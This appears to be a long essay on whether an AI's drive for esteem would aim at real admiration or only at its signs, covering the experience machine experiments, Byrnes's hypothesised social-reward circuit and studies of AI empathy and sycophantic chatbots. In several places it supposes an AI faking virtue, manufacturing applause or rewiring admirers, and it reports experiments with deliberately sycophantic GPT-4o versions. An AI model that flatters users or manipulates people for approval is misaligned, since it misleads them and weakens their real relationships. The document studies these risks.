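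An AI might also have reason to hide that it wanted esteem. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress." Brennan and Pettit think this applies to virtue much more than to skill. A pianist who is plainly showing off can still play brilliantly, but if we learn that a man was kind only to win our approval, we doubt that he is kind. So an AI whose audience knew about its esteem drive could still win admiration for its proofs, but it would struggle to win any for its honesty. Brennan and Pettit mention that one could get round this by manufacturing evidence that one doesn't care what others think.

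### The experience machine

An AI could also do without admirers and give itself the experience of having them. In the 1970s Robert Nozick invented a thought experiment that many philosophers have taken to show that people, at least, would not want this. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you like, including those of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loves you back. You would enter it for life and would not remember having done so. Nozick asks whether you would go in.

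Most people say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, which offers better feelings than ordinary life. When Weijers put the original scenario to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 preferred reality. In a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven, 71% did. The natural explanation is that people want something besides feelings. Philosophers have mostly used the case to argue against the theory that only experiences can make a life go well, which requires a further step from what people want to what is good for them. Using it as evidence about desires doesn't require that step, but it does assume that people refuse because they want the real thing.

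Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them that life outside was worse, only 3 of 24 chose reality, which isn't very surprising, since leaving would have made their lives worse. In a more revealing version, life outside was about as pleasant but unlike anything they had known, and 59% still chose to stay. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, which would also lead people to refuse Nozick's original offer. De Brigard (2025) restates the criticism in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk.

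Basil Smith has suggested a more rational motive, which is that people may want to keep the relationships they already have. Weijers's *Experience machine experiments* set out to investigate this. The motive would explain both results, but it poses a problem for anyone who hopes to show that people want real regard, because the friends people would stay for are friends they met inside the machine. Unless the respondents pictured those friends as other people who were also plugged in, they were choosing to stay with friends who were not real people.

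Weijers tried to design a fairer test. He asked participants what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, where he had most of his enjoyable experiences. This time 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being. His participants were first-year philosophy and marketing students, though he found no significant difference between the two groups.

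Habit doesn't explain all of the resistance to the experience machine. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave people the pleasure without changing their perception of the world, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill's familiarity may account for some of the change, but the pill also doesn't surround anyone with people who aren't there. Some people probably do mind the illusion, though fewer, and less strongly, than the original results suggested.

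People's refusal to enter the machine is also weak evidence about admiration in particular. Some of those who refused said they had responsibilities to other people. A mother might refuse for her children's sake and not care whether an audience was real. Kagan's deceived businessman is a better test, since his case is largely about what other people think of him. But Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements affect our response to comparisons like this one, because the life in touch with reality also does more for the world.

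Another difficulty is that when two lives feel exactly the same, people give up no pleasure by choosing the real one, so even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide the question. Rowland asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and more than 90% chose the one in touch with reality, but they couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. A preference that only breaks ties would be little use in an AI, because the AI would switch to invented admirers as soon as they became slightly easier to get than real ones.

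### Whether the arguments apply to every agent

Parts of these arguments apply to any agent. A frightened courtier's praise would be as poor evidence of his opinions for an AI as it was for Hiero, though the AI might find better evidence. A bribe also can't make anyone freely admire an AI. But an AI with a signal-based drive could accept all of this and go on collecting applause. Perhaps such an AI doesn't want esteem, only applause, but the risk to its audience would be the same whatever we called its drive.

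Hegel's argument would apply most widely, since on a strong reading it concerns any self-conscious being. If it is sound and the AI is self-conscious, the AI needs recognition from someone it regards as free. But the argument about the lord and bondsman, as I have described it, doesn't require everyone to be free. The AI might be satisfied with recognition from a few free people and do as it liked with the rest.

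Xenophon and Adam Smith make more modest claims. Xenophon's Simonides says that the love of honour is rooted "neither in the brute beasts nor in every human being." Smith says Nature gave people both a desire for approval and a desire to deserve it. With only the desire for approval, he thought, people would have wished merely to appear fit for society, and would have faked virtues and hidden vices. An AI could acquire that desire alone. None of these arguments guarantees that an AI would find forced or faked admiration as empty as Hiero said he did.

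## How a brain could make other people's feelings rewarding

Adam Smith said that Nature gave people a desire for approval, but he did not explain how a brain could come to have one. A brain can react to a smile because the eyes can see it, but no sense organ detects the good opinion behind the smile, and children have to learn that other people have opinions at all. If people find it rewarding to be well thought of, something must connect that learned idea to the parts of the brain that produce rewards. Whether the drive aims at real admiration or at its signs depends partly on how that connection works.

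### Why genes cannot point to an opinion

Genes can wire up a reaction to a face fairly directly. Nerve cells in the retina sit in predictable places, so a circuit that grows from them could detect cute faces and trigger a reward. Alex Turner gives this example in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), but he doubts that genes could build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death or their family, or believes that another person outranks them. People learn these concepts after birth, and the concepts probably settle in different places in different brains. Even the broad region that processes language varies from person to person. A circuit that fired at every thought of death would have to connect to the concept of death, and genes don't specify where that will be.

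Turner draws a comparison with programmers who want an AI to value trees, and who plan to give it a goal that looks up how many trees it believes there are. Before training, the AI has no concept of a tree. The programmers can't predict which part of the network will come to represent trees, or how, so they can't write the lookup in advance. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle with a growing brain. He infers that they hard-code only fairly simple things, such as learning rules and reactions to what the senses pick up directly, and that human values grow out of these. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a behaviour-genetics critique of Turner's wider theory, guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions.

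Turner points out that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas from sighted people. A circuit that relied on finding the concept of a person where sighted people have it would miss it in a blind person's brain, so such a circuit can't be what makes blind people care about others. This is his answer to the suggestion that learned concepts might end up in predictable places because everyone learns to see edges before shapes, and shapes before people. He once put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

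One critic replied that evolution had an easier way to give genes access to abstract concepts. Older parts of the brain already controlled fear and other bodily states when the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those older parts will do. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon causes the bodily changes of fear, although nobody is born with the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone could be confident that it gives genes such access.

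The weapon example does show that a learned concept can set off an innate reaction, but it doesn't explain how the right concept gets attached to the right reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He understands the insult through learned concepts of Rita, politics and what people imply, and the resulting pattern of brain activity somehow has to trigger an innate circuit. Learning alone can't explain this connection, because this kind of learning needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right. If the genes can't specify how to detect an insult, they can't provide that signal either.

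### From a face to a feeling

Goslings face a simpler version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that an innate detector for roughly mother-like shapes trains a second circuit during those hours. The second circuit learns to recognise whatever the gosling sees while the detector fires, and then the training stops for good. The genes need to supply only a crude detector, a learning circuit whose output goes to a known place, and a time limit, rather than a description of the particular goose. However, a gosling without its mother will imprint on a boot or a box.

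Byrnes proposed a similar answer for people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into two parts. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes them as a learning subsystem, which learns from experience during life, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. The listener understands Rita's opinion in the learning subsystem, but for it to hurt, it must also reach the steering subsystem.

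The process begins with innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes thinks these all switch on a single flag in the steering subsystem, which means roughly that someone is thinking of another person. A learned predictor learns what other brain activity accompanies the flag, and can later switch the flag on without the detectors. The thought of an absent friend can therefore switch it on, just as people feel nervous when told there is a spider behind them.

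The brain then has to work out what the other person feels. Byrnes relies on people using many of the same concepts for their own feelings and for other people's. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the thought "my stomach is getting punched," so a circuit that has learned to produce a cringe at the second will produce a weaker one at the first. But the steering subsystem couldn't distinguish the two cases from this overlap alone. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling it represents during that time is one it associates with the other person.

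Byrnes illustrates this with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor in her employee's brain learns that talking to Zoe is stressful for the employee, whatever mood Zoe is in. Another learns only what being stressed is like, and only while the employee is attending to her own body. When the employee looks at Zoe, the second predictor keeps working but stops learning. If Zoe seems stressed, it signals stress. If it kept learning, it would gradually stop responding to Zoe, because Zoe is often stressed when the employee is not. Byrnes calls the second predictor's response to Zoe a "transient empathetic simulation," though he says even this may be too grand a term for a learned association between Zoe and stress.

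The steering subsystem now has an indication that another person is feeling good or bad, and two further quantities turn it into a reward. One records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The other is physiological arousal, a brief jump in alertness that marks how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple product captures the main idea:

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*

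Here *p* is how pleased the other person seems, *f* runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend, and *a* is the arousal. Suppose a neighbour and a boss are equally friendly, with an *f* of 0.5, and seem equally pleased, with a *p* of 0.8. If arousal is 0.2 on meeting the neighbour and 1 on meeting the boss, the neighbour's pleasure is worth 0.08 and the boss's 0.4. If a rival as important as the boss had an *f* of −0.5, the same pleasure would be worth −0.4, so seeing it would be unpleasant. The product is only approximate, because Byrnes thinks very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself.

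So far the circuit rewards a friend's happiness, whatever the friend is happy about. For an esteem drive, the friend has to be happy about *us*. Byrnes thinks the same circuit can produce this drive without extra machinery. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost certainly thinking about us. If most of the rewards come at such moments, we learn to want people to feel good about us in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes therefore treats Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward as two products of the same circuit.

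This would also explain why some people want admiration much more than they want others to be happy, even though one circuit produces both desires. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who reacts reliably when someone looks at her or speaks to her, but hardly reacts to people in the corner of her eye or to distant voices. Nearly all her rewards would come from people who were thinking about her, so she would grow up caring more about being liked than about others being happy. He infers that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He hasn't checked whether they do, and doesn't regard it as a strong prediction.

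### Rewards for approval that nobody is there to give

People can also enjoy approval without seeing a face or hearing a voice at that moment. For example, an important person makes a puzzling remark, and an hour later you realise that it was a compliment. You feel the pleasure then, although you have seen and heard nothing new. Byrnes explains such cases by supposing that the reward function itself can generalise from one situation to another.

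He again uses a spider to argue for this. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that is nearby and out of sight. Suppose the brain produced punishment only when a spider was visible. It would fear hidden spiders at first, because they resemble visible ones, but the fear would fade as thoughts of hidden spiders brought no punishment. Someone who saw a spider could then feel better by closing their eyes. If the reward function includes a predictor that has learned what usually accompanies visible spiders, the thought of a hidden one brings a real punishment, and the fear lasts.

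Approval would work the same way. The brain first learns from people who are present, and the learned predictors then respond to anything with a similar meaning, such as a letter, a rumour or a stranger's comment online. They also respond to imagined approval, so a person can be rewarded for approval that no one has ever felt. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, and get a faint reward each time the view is flattering. He traces pride, which some hope could make an AI safer, to this habit.

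### How much of this is evidence and how much is guesswork

Nobody has identified this hypothetical circuit in a brain, and Byrnes is guessing about where its parts might be. For example, he suggests that the flag for thinking of a person might belong to one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He calls his division of the brain into two subsystems "rock-solid" in his own mind, feels confident about innate detectors and learned predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the momentary reading of other people's feelings. He describes the reward circuit itself as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint version from May, only sketches an answer, according to its abstract.

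Some of his evidence is introspective. He says that when a friend is impressed by something he has done, he feels proudest at the moment he imagines the friend's feeling. He thinks the expression "I can't wait to see the look on his face" describes the same experience. These observations suggest that an imagined feeling can set off a reward, but they don't explain how the brain does it. He also argues by elimination, since he can't think of another way to build most social instincts out of the parts he believes the brain has. Anyone who doubts his general picture of the brain has little reason to accept that argument.

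Byrnes's case that the drive is innate rests on more familiar facts. Children crave admiration from a very early age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults do too, and Byrnes says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do far more for him. He believes the desire exists in all cultures, and he thinks it varies between people as hunger and sensitivity to pain do, whereas nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails.

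None of these facts rules out learning. In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes himself points out that people everywhere might learn the same habit because they have similar brains and lives, and everyone finds out early that good things happen to people whom others like. Variation between people is also weak evidence against learning, since people differ enormously in how well they play chess, which is a learned skill. The Tom Hanks example is better evidence because it separates the wish for admiration from its usual benefits. But Hanks's good opinion would still be more useful than the bureaucrat's, because it would make an excellent story to tell other people.

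Byrnes also argues from his view of how the brain learns. He thinks a person keeps wanting something for its own sake only if they regularly get an innate reward within about a second of it. Otherwise, they must be consciously pursuing it as a means to something else, as when someone goes upstairs to get a sweater. People who enjoy a compliment are seldom thinking about its long-term advantages, so on this view the compliment must produce a reward directly. But he grants that the reward can depend on learned predictors, so even if he is right, much of the drive could still come from experience.

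Animal studies support the idea that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control innate social behaviour, at least in rodents, but they don't yet support this particular circuit. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. He concedes that the rats may not have represented each other's feelings at all. They might make a certain squeak when they are happy and find it rewarding to hear others make it. A rat like that would help its friends in order to hear the squeak, much as an AI with a signal-based drive would give good talks to get applause.

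He does propose a way to look for the circuit. Researchers could find the brainstem cells that detect faces, trace where their connections go, and study the cells at the other end one group at a time. If one of those groups also became active when an animal heard or smelled a companion, it would be a good candidate for the flag.

### An impression of someone's feelings

If Byrnes is right about the circuit, its reward follows how another person *seems* to feel about us, which is different from both the signals and the person's actual feeling. The compliment that took an hour to sink in shows that the signals aren't enough, because the words gave no pleasure until their recipient understood them. Hiero's complaint about flattery fits too. If he suspects that a courtier is frightened, the courtier no longer seems pleased, and Hiero doesn't enjoy the praise.

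But this impression is closer to a gut feeling than to a considered belief. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though they know it can't get out. Byrnes uses this example to explain why people feel uneasy about breaking a rule even when they are sure nobody will find out. Pleasant impressions presumably work the same way, so a warm smile could please someone who knew it was false. That would help explain why Smith's liar enjoys the company's admiration for adventures he knows he never had.

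The impression is also of a feeling, which is not quite an opinion. According to Byrnes, the steering subsystem can use the information that Zoe is pleased, but not that she is looking at a saxophone, because it has no concept of a saxophone. Presumably it also couldn't use her view that a proof is elegant. An envious rival who thinks your proof is superb admires you, but what she feels when she thinks of you is unpleasant. A colleague who laughs at your expense feels pleasure without admiring you. If the circuit gets these cases right, the friend-or-enemy setting must be the reason, because it makes an enemy's misery welcome and an enemy's laughter painful. A drive built on this circuit would respond more directly to warmth than to esteem in Brennan and Pettit's sense, which is an evaluation.

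Byrnes lists ways in which another person's suffering can fail to trigger sympathy, and he thinks the same ones apply to disapproval. For example, suppose a lecturer's friend in the front row finds her talk dreadful. His disapproval won't hurt her if she isn't thinking about him, or if she is looking at him but thinking about his tie rather than about him as a person. If she sees him as an enemy, his displeasure may even be gratifying. If he seems unimportant to her, it will hardly affect her. She may also misread him and take his grimace for concentration.

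Disapproval hurts and each of these relieves the hurt, so people have a motive to bring them about. Someone whose friends look down on her hobby stops mentioning it, or drifts away and finds friends who think it's wonderful. Byrnes says the same of sympathy, since the easiest way to stop feeling bad about a suffering friend is to look away. He thinks the puzzle is why people don't always do this.

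Powerful people can go further than most in choosing who surrounds them. In Byrnes's example, the boss who ends up among flunkies needn't have planned to deceive himself. He keeps choosing advisers who beam at him over those who frown, until none who frown are left. His brain circuit then produces the same reward as if everyone he meets were really delighted with him, because they all seem to be.

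The human drive need not be purely belief-based, though this may make it look that way. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. An employee who gets a reward whenever she thinks that Zoe is impressed with her would come to want Zoe to be impressed. She might well refuse a pill that would make her falsely certain of Zoe's respect, because considering it means picturing Zoe still thinking little of her. But she might avoid Zoe's eye in the corridor every morning, because she can look away without planning to or picturing Zoe's contempt.

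The circuit does less to protect the admirer. If the employee could rewire Zoe's brain to adore her, she would be imagining a Zoe who really did adore her, and the mechanism doesn't check how the adoration came about. She might also imagine how horrified Zoe would be to learn of the plan, and that would count against it. How much would depend on whether she was thinking about the horrified Zoe or the adoring one.

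### Whose approval feels good

Approval from some people matters far more than approval from others. Byrnes used to explain this by saying that the thought that Tom admires you is rewarding in proportion to how much you admire Tom. If that were right, an esteem drive would include some respect for the audience, and admiration from a flunky you despise would bring little reward.

Byrnes has since changed his mind and now thinks the size of the reward depends on how important and high-stakes the other person feels. Arousal plays this role in the circuit. Praise from a boss can make someone's week even if they only mildly admire the boss. Byrnes's nine-year-old son longs to impress his parents, but he cared very little about impressing a four-year-old who used to visit and idolised him. Admiration still matters indirectly, because someone we admire can hurt us by thinking badly of us, which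 raises the stakes. Many other things also raise the stakes, including height, which Byrnes thinks people react to innately because a tall person could probably beat them up.

The revision makes the drive less selective than it is in Brennan and Pettit's model, where discerning observers count for more. Good judges are often important to us, but bullies can be too. Someone's power over us would make their approval more exciting, whether or not they knew what they were talking about, as long as we didn't see them as an enemy. People might still learn to prefer informed admirers, but on this account the preference isn't innate.

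An AI built on the same plan might find no human important if nobody could harm or help it. If its arousal also worked like ours, everyone's approval would then count for as little as the four-year-old's did. Its designers would have to find another way to make people's opinions feel important to it.

### Whether evolution made people want status itself

Eli Tyre drew a more optimistic lesson from human status-seeking in a forum post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. People who worry about AI often cite evolution as an example of training gone wrong. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our genes, but it left us with a desire for sex, which contraception lets us satisfy without having children. Tyre thought evolution seemed to have succeeded better with status. The marks of high status vary between cultures and now include technical skill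 and academic citations, which our ancestors had never heard of. People still recognise them and will spend decades on a career to acquire them.

Many readers disagreed, and Tyre later called the post badly written and restated it more narrowly. He was arguing against the claim that evolution *can't* give an organism an abstract goal, only a taste for things close to the senses, such as sugar. He granted that male sexual preferences fit that claim fairly well. Men like certain visible features that were associated with fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. But he couldn't think of a similar list of features for status. People seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they can't just be after smiles and long looks. He added that this doesn't show that evolution aligned humans, or that alignment is easy.

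Byrnes had objected to the original post, arguing that status-seeking doesn't require a single concept of status. In his example, a boy named Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a movie star. An observer can call both status-seeking, but Bob may not connect them. He may only have an innate system that marks each imagined future as desirable when it comes up. Byrnes compares him to a caveman who plans carefully to get meat and vegetables but has never thought of the two as one activity called eating. Tyre replied that people seek prestige in such varied circumstances that an implicit concept of it, connected to their planning, seemed more likely than a collection of separate tendencies.

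The behaviour of someone like Bob wouldn't easily settle this, because he would pursue both ambitions with the same energy either way. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes had proposed that people have innate drives to feel liked or feared, and that these lead to status because being liked or feared tends to put people in charge. He has since argued that genes can lead people to want status but can't specify status itself as the thing they want.

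Another objection to Tyre's argument is that we may have looked at what people pursue and called it status, in which case it's no surprise that they pursue it accurately. Tyre raised this possibility himself in a footnote, and a later reviewer of the post developed it with an example. Some other primates treat being groomed as a mark of rank, but learning this didn't make the reviewer want to be groomed. If people wanted status in a sense that covered all animals, grooming should have had at least some appeal. On this view, humans want whatever their genes and upbringing lead them to want, and "human status" is our name for it. Inclusive genetic fitness, the measure of how well an organism spreads its genes, is different because theory defines it independently of what anyone wants, so we can check whether people aim at it. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has defined status well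 enough to make the same check.

Other readers saw what looked like misfires. People put a lot of effort into levelling up video game characters, or become attached to Taylor Swift or LeBron James from a distance, with little benefit in the rest of their lives. The reviewer answered that this shows only that people want human status in a broad sense that includes standing among gamers. That answer works for a player whose friends admire his character, but is less convincing for someone who plays alone. It also illustrates the worry about the arrow, because it widens the definition to cover the counterexample.

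Another possible explanation, suggested by commenters, is that people seek status because it gives them influence over the future, which helps with almost any goal. Evolution then wouldn't have needed to make status a goal in itself. This is surely partly right, but it poorly explains why some people want recognition they can't use. Byrnes rejects this explanation and maintains that some of the drive is innate.

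In his later reply to Tyre, he uses the mechanism to explain the forums. The reward starts with people in the same room and spreads to situations with a similar meaning, including praise from a stranger online. He thinks evolution managed this because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept of happiness. Genetic fitness had no such overlap, so the method wouldn't work for an arbitrary abstract goal. If so, Tyre is right that people can come to want things they never directly sense, but the example is less encouraging for designers than it first appears, unless what they want an AI to value also involves feelings the AI itself has.

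Tyre's forum example is only partial evidence of what an esteem drive aims at. A forum has no faces, but it has votes, replies and follower counts, which are all signals of admiration. Someone who posts there every day might want the readers' respect, or might have learned to want higher counts. The example rules out a drive for a short list of signals that people are born recognising, but not a drive for signals they have learned.

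Byrnes himself expects that in some circumstances the human drive will be satisfied without real status, for example if everyone gets addicted to sycophantic digital friends in the future. A digital friend could seem delighted with its user, and by his account of the circuit, that impression itself produces the reward. If the friend had no feelings, its user would be in the same position as the AI that filled a lecture hall with mindless listeners, except that the user might not have meant to create an audience.

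## What people do when praise and admiration come apart

A digital friend could make its user feel admired without admiring anyone. Psychologists have studied milder versions of this, asking people how they feel after receiving kind words from a machine or a flatterer. The most informative experiments keep the words the same and change who people believe wrote them. If people want only the signs of admiration, the supposed writer shouldn't matter, but if they want someone to have meant the words, believing that a machine wrote them should make them less pleasing.

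### The same words from a person or a machine

Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies of this kind with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some people that another participant was writing it. People who believed this found the reply more empathic than those who were told that an AI was writing it.

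In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated this first study with a different language model and 272 participants. The difference was *d* = 0.47, somewhat larger than the 0.34 Zhao gives for the original 725 participants. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At 0.34, the average person who believed the writer was human gave a higher rating than about 63% of those who believed it was an AI.

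Both studies also asked how much warmth, energy and trust people felt between themselves and the writer. The original difference was 0.43 and Zhao's was 0.37. On this measure, Zhao's participants gave the reply 77.6 out of 100 if they thought a person had written it and 69.7 if they thought an AI had, which is only about a tenth lower. No group received a dull reply or none at all, so we can't tell how much of the 69.7 was due to the kind words.

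Zhao also divided empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. The label clearly affected the ratings for sharing and caring, but its effect on understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues likewise report that their results came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and care. This makes sense if people think a machine can work out what they feel but can't feel anything about it. They could then accept "You must have been exhausted" from a machine but not believe "I was so sorry to read this", which is true only if the writer was sorry.

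In the studies above, an AI always wrote the words. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately varied who wrote a reply and who participants were told had written it. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat replied. The researchers then told each participant, truthfully or not, that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, and 456 people rated what they received. People felt more heard when the AI had written the reply, but less heard when they were told that it had.

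A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalysed the data and found that the label accounted for about 6% of the variation in how heard people felt, and the actual writer for about 5%. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people feel less heard, by about the same amount whether a human or an AI had written it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate, because the AI's better wording roughly made up for the label. The label also affected how connected people felt to the writer (8% of the variation) much more than how accurate they found the reply (1.5%), which fits Zhao's result.

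Some of the penalty might be ordinary distrust of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic when the label named a human author instead of an AI (*d* = 0.27). They also rated it as more reliable, by almost the same amount, even though an author's concern for the patient doesn't make medical advice more reliable. Telling people that a human and an AI had written the advice together lowered their ratings as much as telling them that an AI had written it alone.

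### Choosing a person but preferring the machine's words

Ratings show how people respond to a reply they have already received. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) also let people choose whom to hear from. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 distressing situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI".

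Participants chose the human deck 57.1% of the time. In two further studies, each with nearly 200 students, the figures were 57.8% and 62.1%. Yet they consistently rated the AI's replies higher. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where research assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points in the third, which used unusually good human replies, some written by trained crisis responders.

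This is better evidence of a desire for the real thing than Rowland's comparison of two equally pleasant lives, because here people gave up replies they rated more highly. But the preference was weak. People chose the human deck only 57% of the time, and a quarter of those in the first study chose the AI most of the time. Some may also have kept picking the human deck in the hope that the next reply would be better.

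Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. Anyone willing to wait that long must want more than to receive kind words quickly. But they might want only to believe that someone cared, and be unable to believe that of a chatbot.

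### Praise that depends on what you did

*Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) used brain imaging to compare praise that depends on performance with praise that doesn't. Students lay in a scanner and looked for a letter T among many Ls, and cartoon faces in different colours commented on their answers. One face said "Excellent! Nice" after a fast response and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. A second face said "Excellent! Nice" in both cases, and a third showed only a row of Xs. The students had learned in practice how each face responded.

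Among the 31 students whose scans the researchers analysed, the right nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, was more active after sincere praise than after flattery. The students also said the sincere face pleased them more, even though only that face criticised them. They still preferred the flatterer to the row of Xs. Students with a strong general wish for praise leaned more towards the flatterer than the others did.

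The imaging result is fragile. The difference appeared in one of the five regions that the researchers had picked in advance, and a whole-brain search found no difference. In those five regions, neither kind of praise produced activity significantly different from that produced by the row of Xs.

Even if the result holds up, it is weak evidence about whether people want real admiration, because neither face had a mind with which to admire the students. The sincere face was a program that compared response times with an average. The students may have liked finding out how they were doing, which a stopwatch could also have shown them. That would fit Adam Smith's idea that praise pleases us partly as evidence of our own merit.

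### Flattery that works anyway, and likes

Flattery can affect people who have good reason to discount it. Fujiwara and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogg and Nass (1997), in which flattery from a computer could make people as willing to continue a task as sincere praise did. They also cite Chan and Sengupta (2010), who found that flattery persuaded consumers who could tell it was insincere. But other marketing research suggests that flattery makes customers less trusting of a salesperson and less willing to buy.

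These experiments show that empty praise can influence people, but not that it gives them what they want. A shop assistant's insincere gushing may put a shopper in a better mood and lead her to buy a coat, without convincing her that the assistant admires her or giving her the good opinion she may have wanted.

Likes on social media seem to be a purer case of people pursuing a signal. In *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?* (2026), Huys and Orben discuss work by Mirea and colleagues, who used three Twitter datasets and found that people posted more after receiving likes. The effect was stronger in people with depression or more depressive symptoms, and in one dataset it appeared only in people with heightened symptoms. Huys and Orben find this striking because depression usually reduces people's enjoyment of things, and depressed people have responded less to rewards in laboratory studies. They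 suggest that some patients may feel compelled to pursue rewards that no longer do them any good.

So people may chase likes without getting much from them. But the study was correlational, so it doesn't establish whether depression makes people more sensitive to likes, the reverse, or whether something else causes both. It also can't show whether people respond to the like itself or to the approval behind it, because most people who press the button presumably do like the post, at least a little. Researchers could test this by telling users that bots had produced half of their likes and seeing whether those likes still led to more posting.

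### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. In a reversal of the label experiments, everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers varied how it talked. The sycophantic version agreed with people and supported their reasoning, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Some studies added a challenging version that questioned people's views. All three versions were OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions.

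The first study asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They cared more about getting emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and esteem support (*d* = 0.64), meaning validation and recognition of their strengths, from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted information equally from both. In the second study, 391 people each discussed a problem with one version of the AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated it higher on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and esteem support (*d* = 0.73), but no higher on information. The sycophantic AI therefore supplied more of what people had said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

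A single conversation with a sycophantic AI also changed how people felt about talking to friends. In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then imagined discussing it with someone they trusted. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

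The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on topics the researchers chose because agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral version. The sycophantic group also felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, although it had no memory of earlier conversations.

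People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. The lower satisfaction was associated with how close the AI came to matching their friends at making them feel understood. Humans led the AI on this measure by 0.56 points in the neutral group but by only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues think this comparison lowered satisfaction. That is plausible, but the statistics can't establish it, because the researchers controlled which AI people used and not how they felt about their friends. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, which counts against the idea that it simply turned people against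 their friends.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and chose which one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third that chance would predict. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

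Nobody had told these participants that one of the AIs was designed to agree with them, so some may have taken its agreement for an independent judgement that they were right. Their choice therefore doesn't establish that people prefer flattery to honest opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether people would still choose the agreeable AI if they knew how it worked.

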